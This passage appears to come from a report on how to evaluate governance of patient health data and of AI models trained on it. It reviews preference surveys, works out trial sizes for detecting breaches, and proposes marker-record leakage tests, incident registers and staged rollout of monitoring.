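In *Patients' and Publics' Preferences for Data-Intensive Health Research Governance* (Muller, van Thiel and colleagues, 2022), 39.3% of 987 patients and members of the public called it fairly important to involve people like them in judging data requests, and 21.4% called it extremely important. These answers don't measure how many would refuse to share their data without that involvement. Support for research can exceed willingness to take part. In *A Survey of U.S Adults' Opinions* (Kaufman, Baker and colleagues, 2016), 79% of 2,601 American adults supported a planned national health study,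 but only 54% said they would probably or definitely join it.

Many people may not mind much how an organisation governs their data. In an American survey of 13,000 patients, about two thirds were willing to take part in research regardless of the type of consent or amount of data sharing, according to *Studying the impact of translational genomic research*. Black respondents, people with lower incomes or less education, and those with less trust in researchers were more reluctant. A patient panel might therefore matter to these groups even if it barely changes overall willingness to take part, so a study of its effects should report results for each group separately.

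People also disagree about how much they want to decide personally. Of 1,510 respondents in *Attitudes of Longitudinal Study Participants and Members of the Public*, most of them members of long-running British studies, 39% thought one consent at the start was enough, while 41.7% wanted to be asked every time. A panel could act for people who are satisfied with one consent, but it wouldn't give individual choice to those who want to be asked each time.

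Randomised experiments on consent are practical. *Patient Perspectives About Decisions to Share Medical Data and Biospecimens for Research* analysed the choices of 1,246 patients, each randomly given one of four consent forms. Each form was either simple or detailed, and either opt-in or opt-out. With about 310 patients per form, such an experiment can reliably detect a difference of about 11 percentage points between two forms. The hospital could use the same design to compare a form that promises a patient panel with one that doesn't.

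Researchers haven't always tested the role of participants, even when they could have. In *Public preferences for health data sharing governance*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had Chinese adults choose between arrangements that differed in data holder, purpose, data type, legal protection and incentives. None of the arrangements included oversight by participants.

None of these surveys and experiments tracked breaches, identifications or injuries, or counted withdrawals after participants gained a say in governance. UK Biobank's withdrawals followed bad news, not a change in governance. The comparisons of open and gated resources cover datasets, not model weights. On this evidence, nobody has shown that participation prevents harm, or that gated weights cause less harm than open ones. Both claims are plausible, but they rest on arguments about how the safeguards work and on tests of what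 attackers can extract.

### How large a trial would have to be

The obvious test would randomly assign projects to stricter or looser rules and count the breaches. Suppose that under the looser rules one project in 1,000 has a breach each year, and the stricter rules halve that. The number of project-years needed in each arm is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

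where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two yearly rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With *p*₁ = 0.001 and *p*₂ = 0.0005, *n* is about 47,000. A repository with 4,000 active projects, half under each set of rules, would need more than 23 years.

| Event rate under looser rules | Rate under stricter rules | Observations needed in each arm |
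|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 470,000 |

If only one breach in ten is detected, the trial needs the 470,000 in the last row. Serious injuries to patients are presumably rarer than breaches, so a trial that counted injuries would have to be larger.

Stricter rules can also make breaches easier to find, so a successful safeguard can appear to have failed. Suppose the rules halve the true breach rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, but better monitoring raises the share of breaches found from 10% to 40%. The recorded rate then doubles from 0.01% to 0.02%. A fair trial would need equally thorough monitoring in both arms.

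### Studies that are small enough to run

Based on the table, one way round the problem is to measure events that happen more often, which the hospital can create by planting marker records. It could write notes for 2,000 invented patients, add a random half of them to the training data and keep the other half out. Comparing an attacker's success on the two halves would measure leakage without exposing anyone. If a new training method cut the share of markers an attacker could extract from 10% to 5%, about 430 markers in each version of the model would be enough to detect the change.

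The same markers can show how much each level of access adds to leakage. Three teams of attackers with the same time and computing budget would try to recover them. The first would see only the model's text answers, the second would also see its numerical scores, and the third would have the weights. If all three recovered about the same number of markers, hosting would do little to prevent leakage from that model, though it would still let the hospital switch the model off.

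Simulated attacks measure what an attacker could get, but not how often people try. The expected number of successful attacks is roughly the number of people with access, multiplied by the share who attack and by their chance of success. Gated release is meant to reduce the first two factors, which markers inside the model can't measure. Invented patients may also be less distinctive than the real patients most at risk, so the hospital should include some with rare combinations of illnesses.

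A mandatory incident register would help count real attacks and mistakes. NHS England's *Data sharing audits* already lists audits of data recipients by year. A fuller register would record every known incident, including how it was discovered, how many people it affected and how many projects were active at the time, which is needed to calculate an incident rate.

Registers can also reveal roughly how much they miss if they draw on two sources. Suppose recipients report 30 incidents in a year, random audits find 20, and six appear on both lists. The audits found six of the 30 reported incidents, or 20%. If they also found 20% of all incidents, the total would be

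20 / 0.20 = 100

although the two lists together contain only 44. The estimate assumes that reporting an incident doesn't change the chance that auditors find it. If both sources mostly catch the conspicuous ones, the true total is higher.

An organisation can also measure the effect of a new rule if it doesn't introduce the rule everywhere at once. NIH has 21 restricted-access genomic repositories, and its December 2025 draft policy cites GAO's recommendation to monitor researchers proactively (Federal Register, 2025). NIH could start monitoring in a few randomly chosen repositories and add more every six months. Comparing the monitored repositories with those still waiting would separate the effect of monitoring from general trends, such as better tools for attacking models.

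Twenty-one repositories would produce too few breaches to compare, but NIH could compare how often data are used outside the approved purpose. If a quarter of papers depart from their approved aims, as in Maupin and colleagues' sample, about 150 papers in each group could be enough to detect a fall to an eighth. In practice more would be needed, because papers from the same repository tend to resemble each other. Using data beyond what people agreed to is itself a downstream harm, so this outcome measures harm more directly than a trust score does.

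The hospital could test its patient panel in a similar way. It would write 40 fictional requests for access to the model, half with a hidden problem, such as a study likely to stigmatise the small community nearby. The access committee would judge them once with the panel's advice and once without, with different members each time. The hospital could then count how many bad requests the panel helped to stop, how many good ones it blocked and how many weeks it added.
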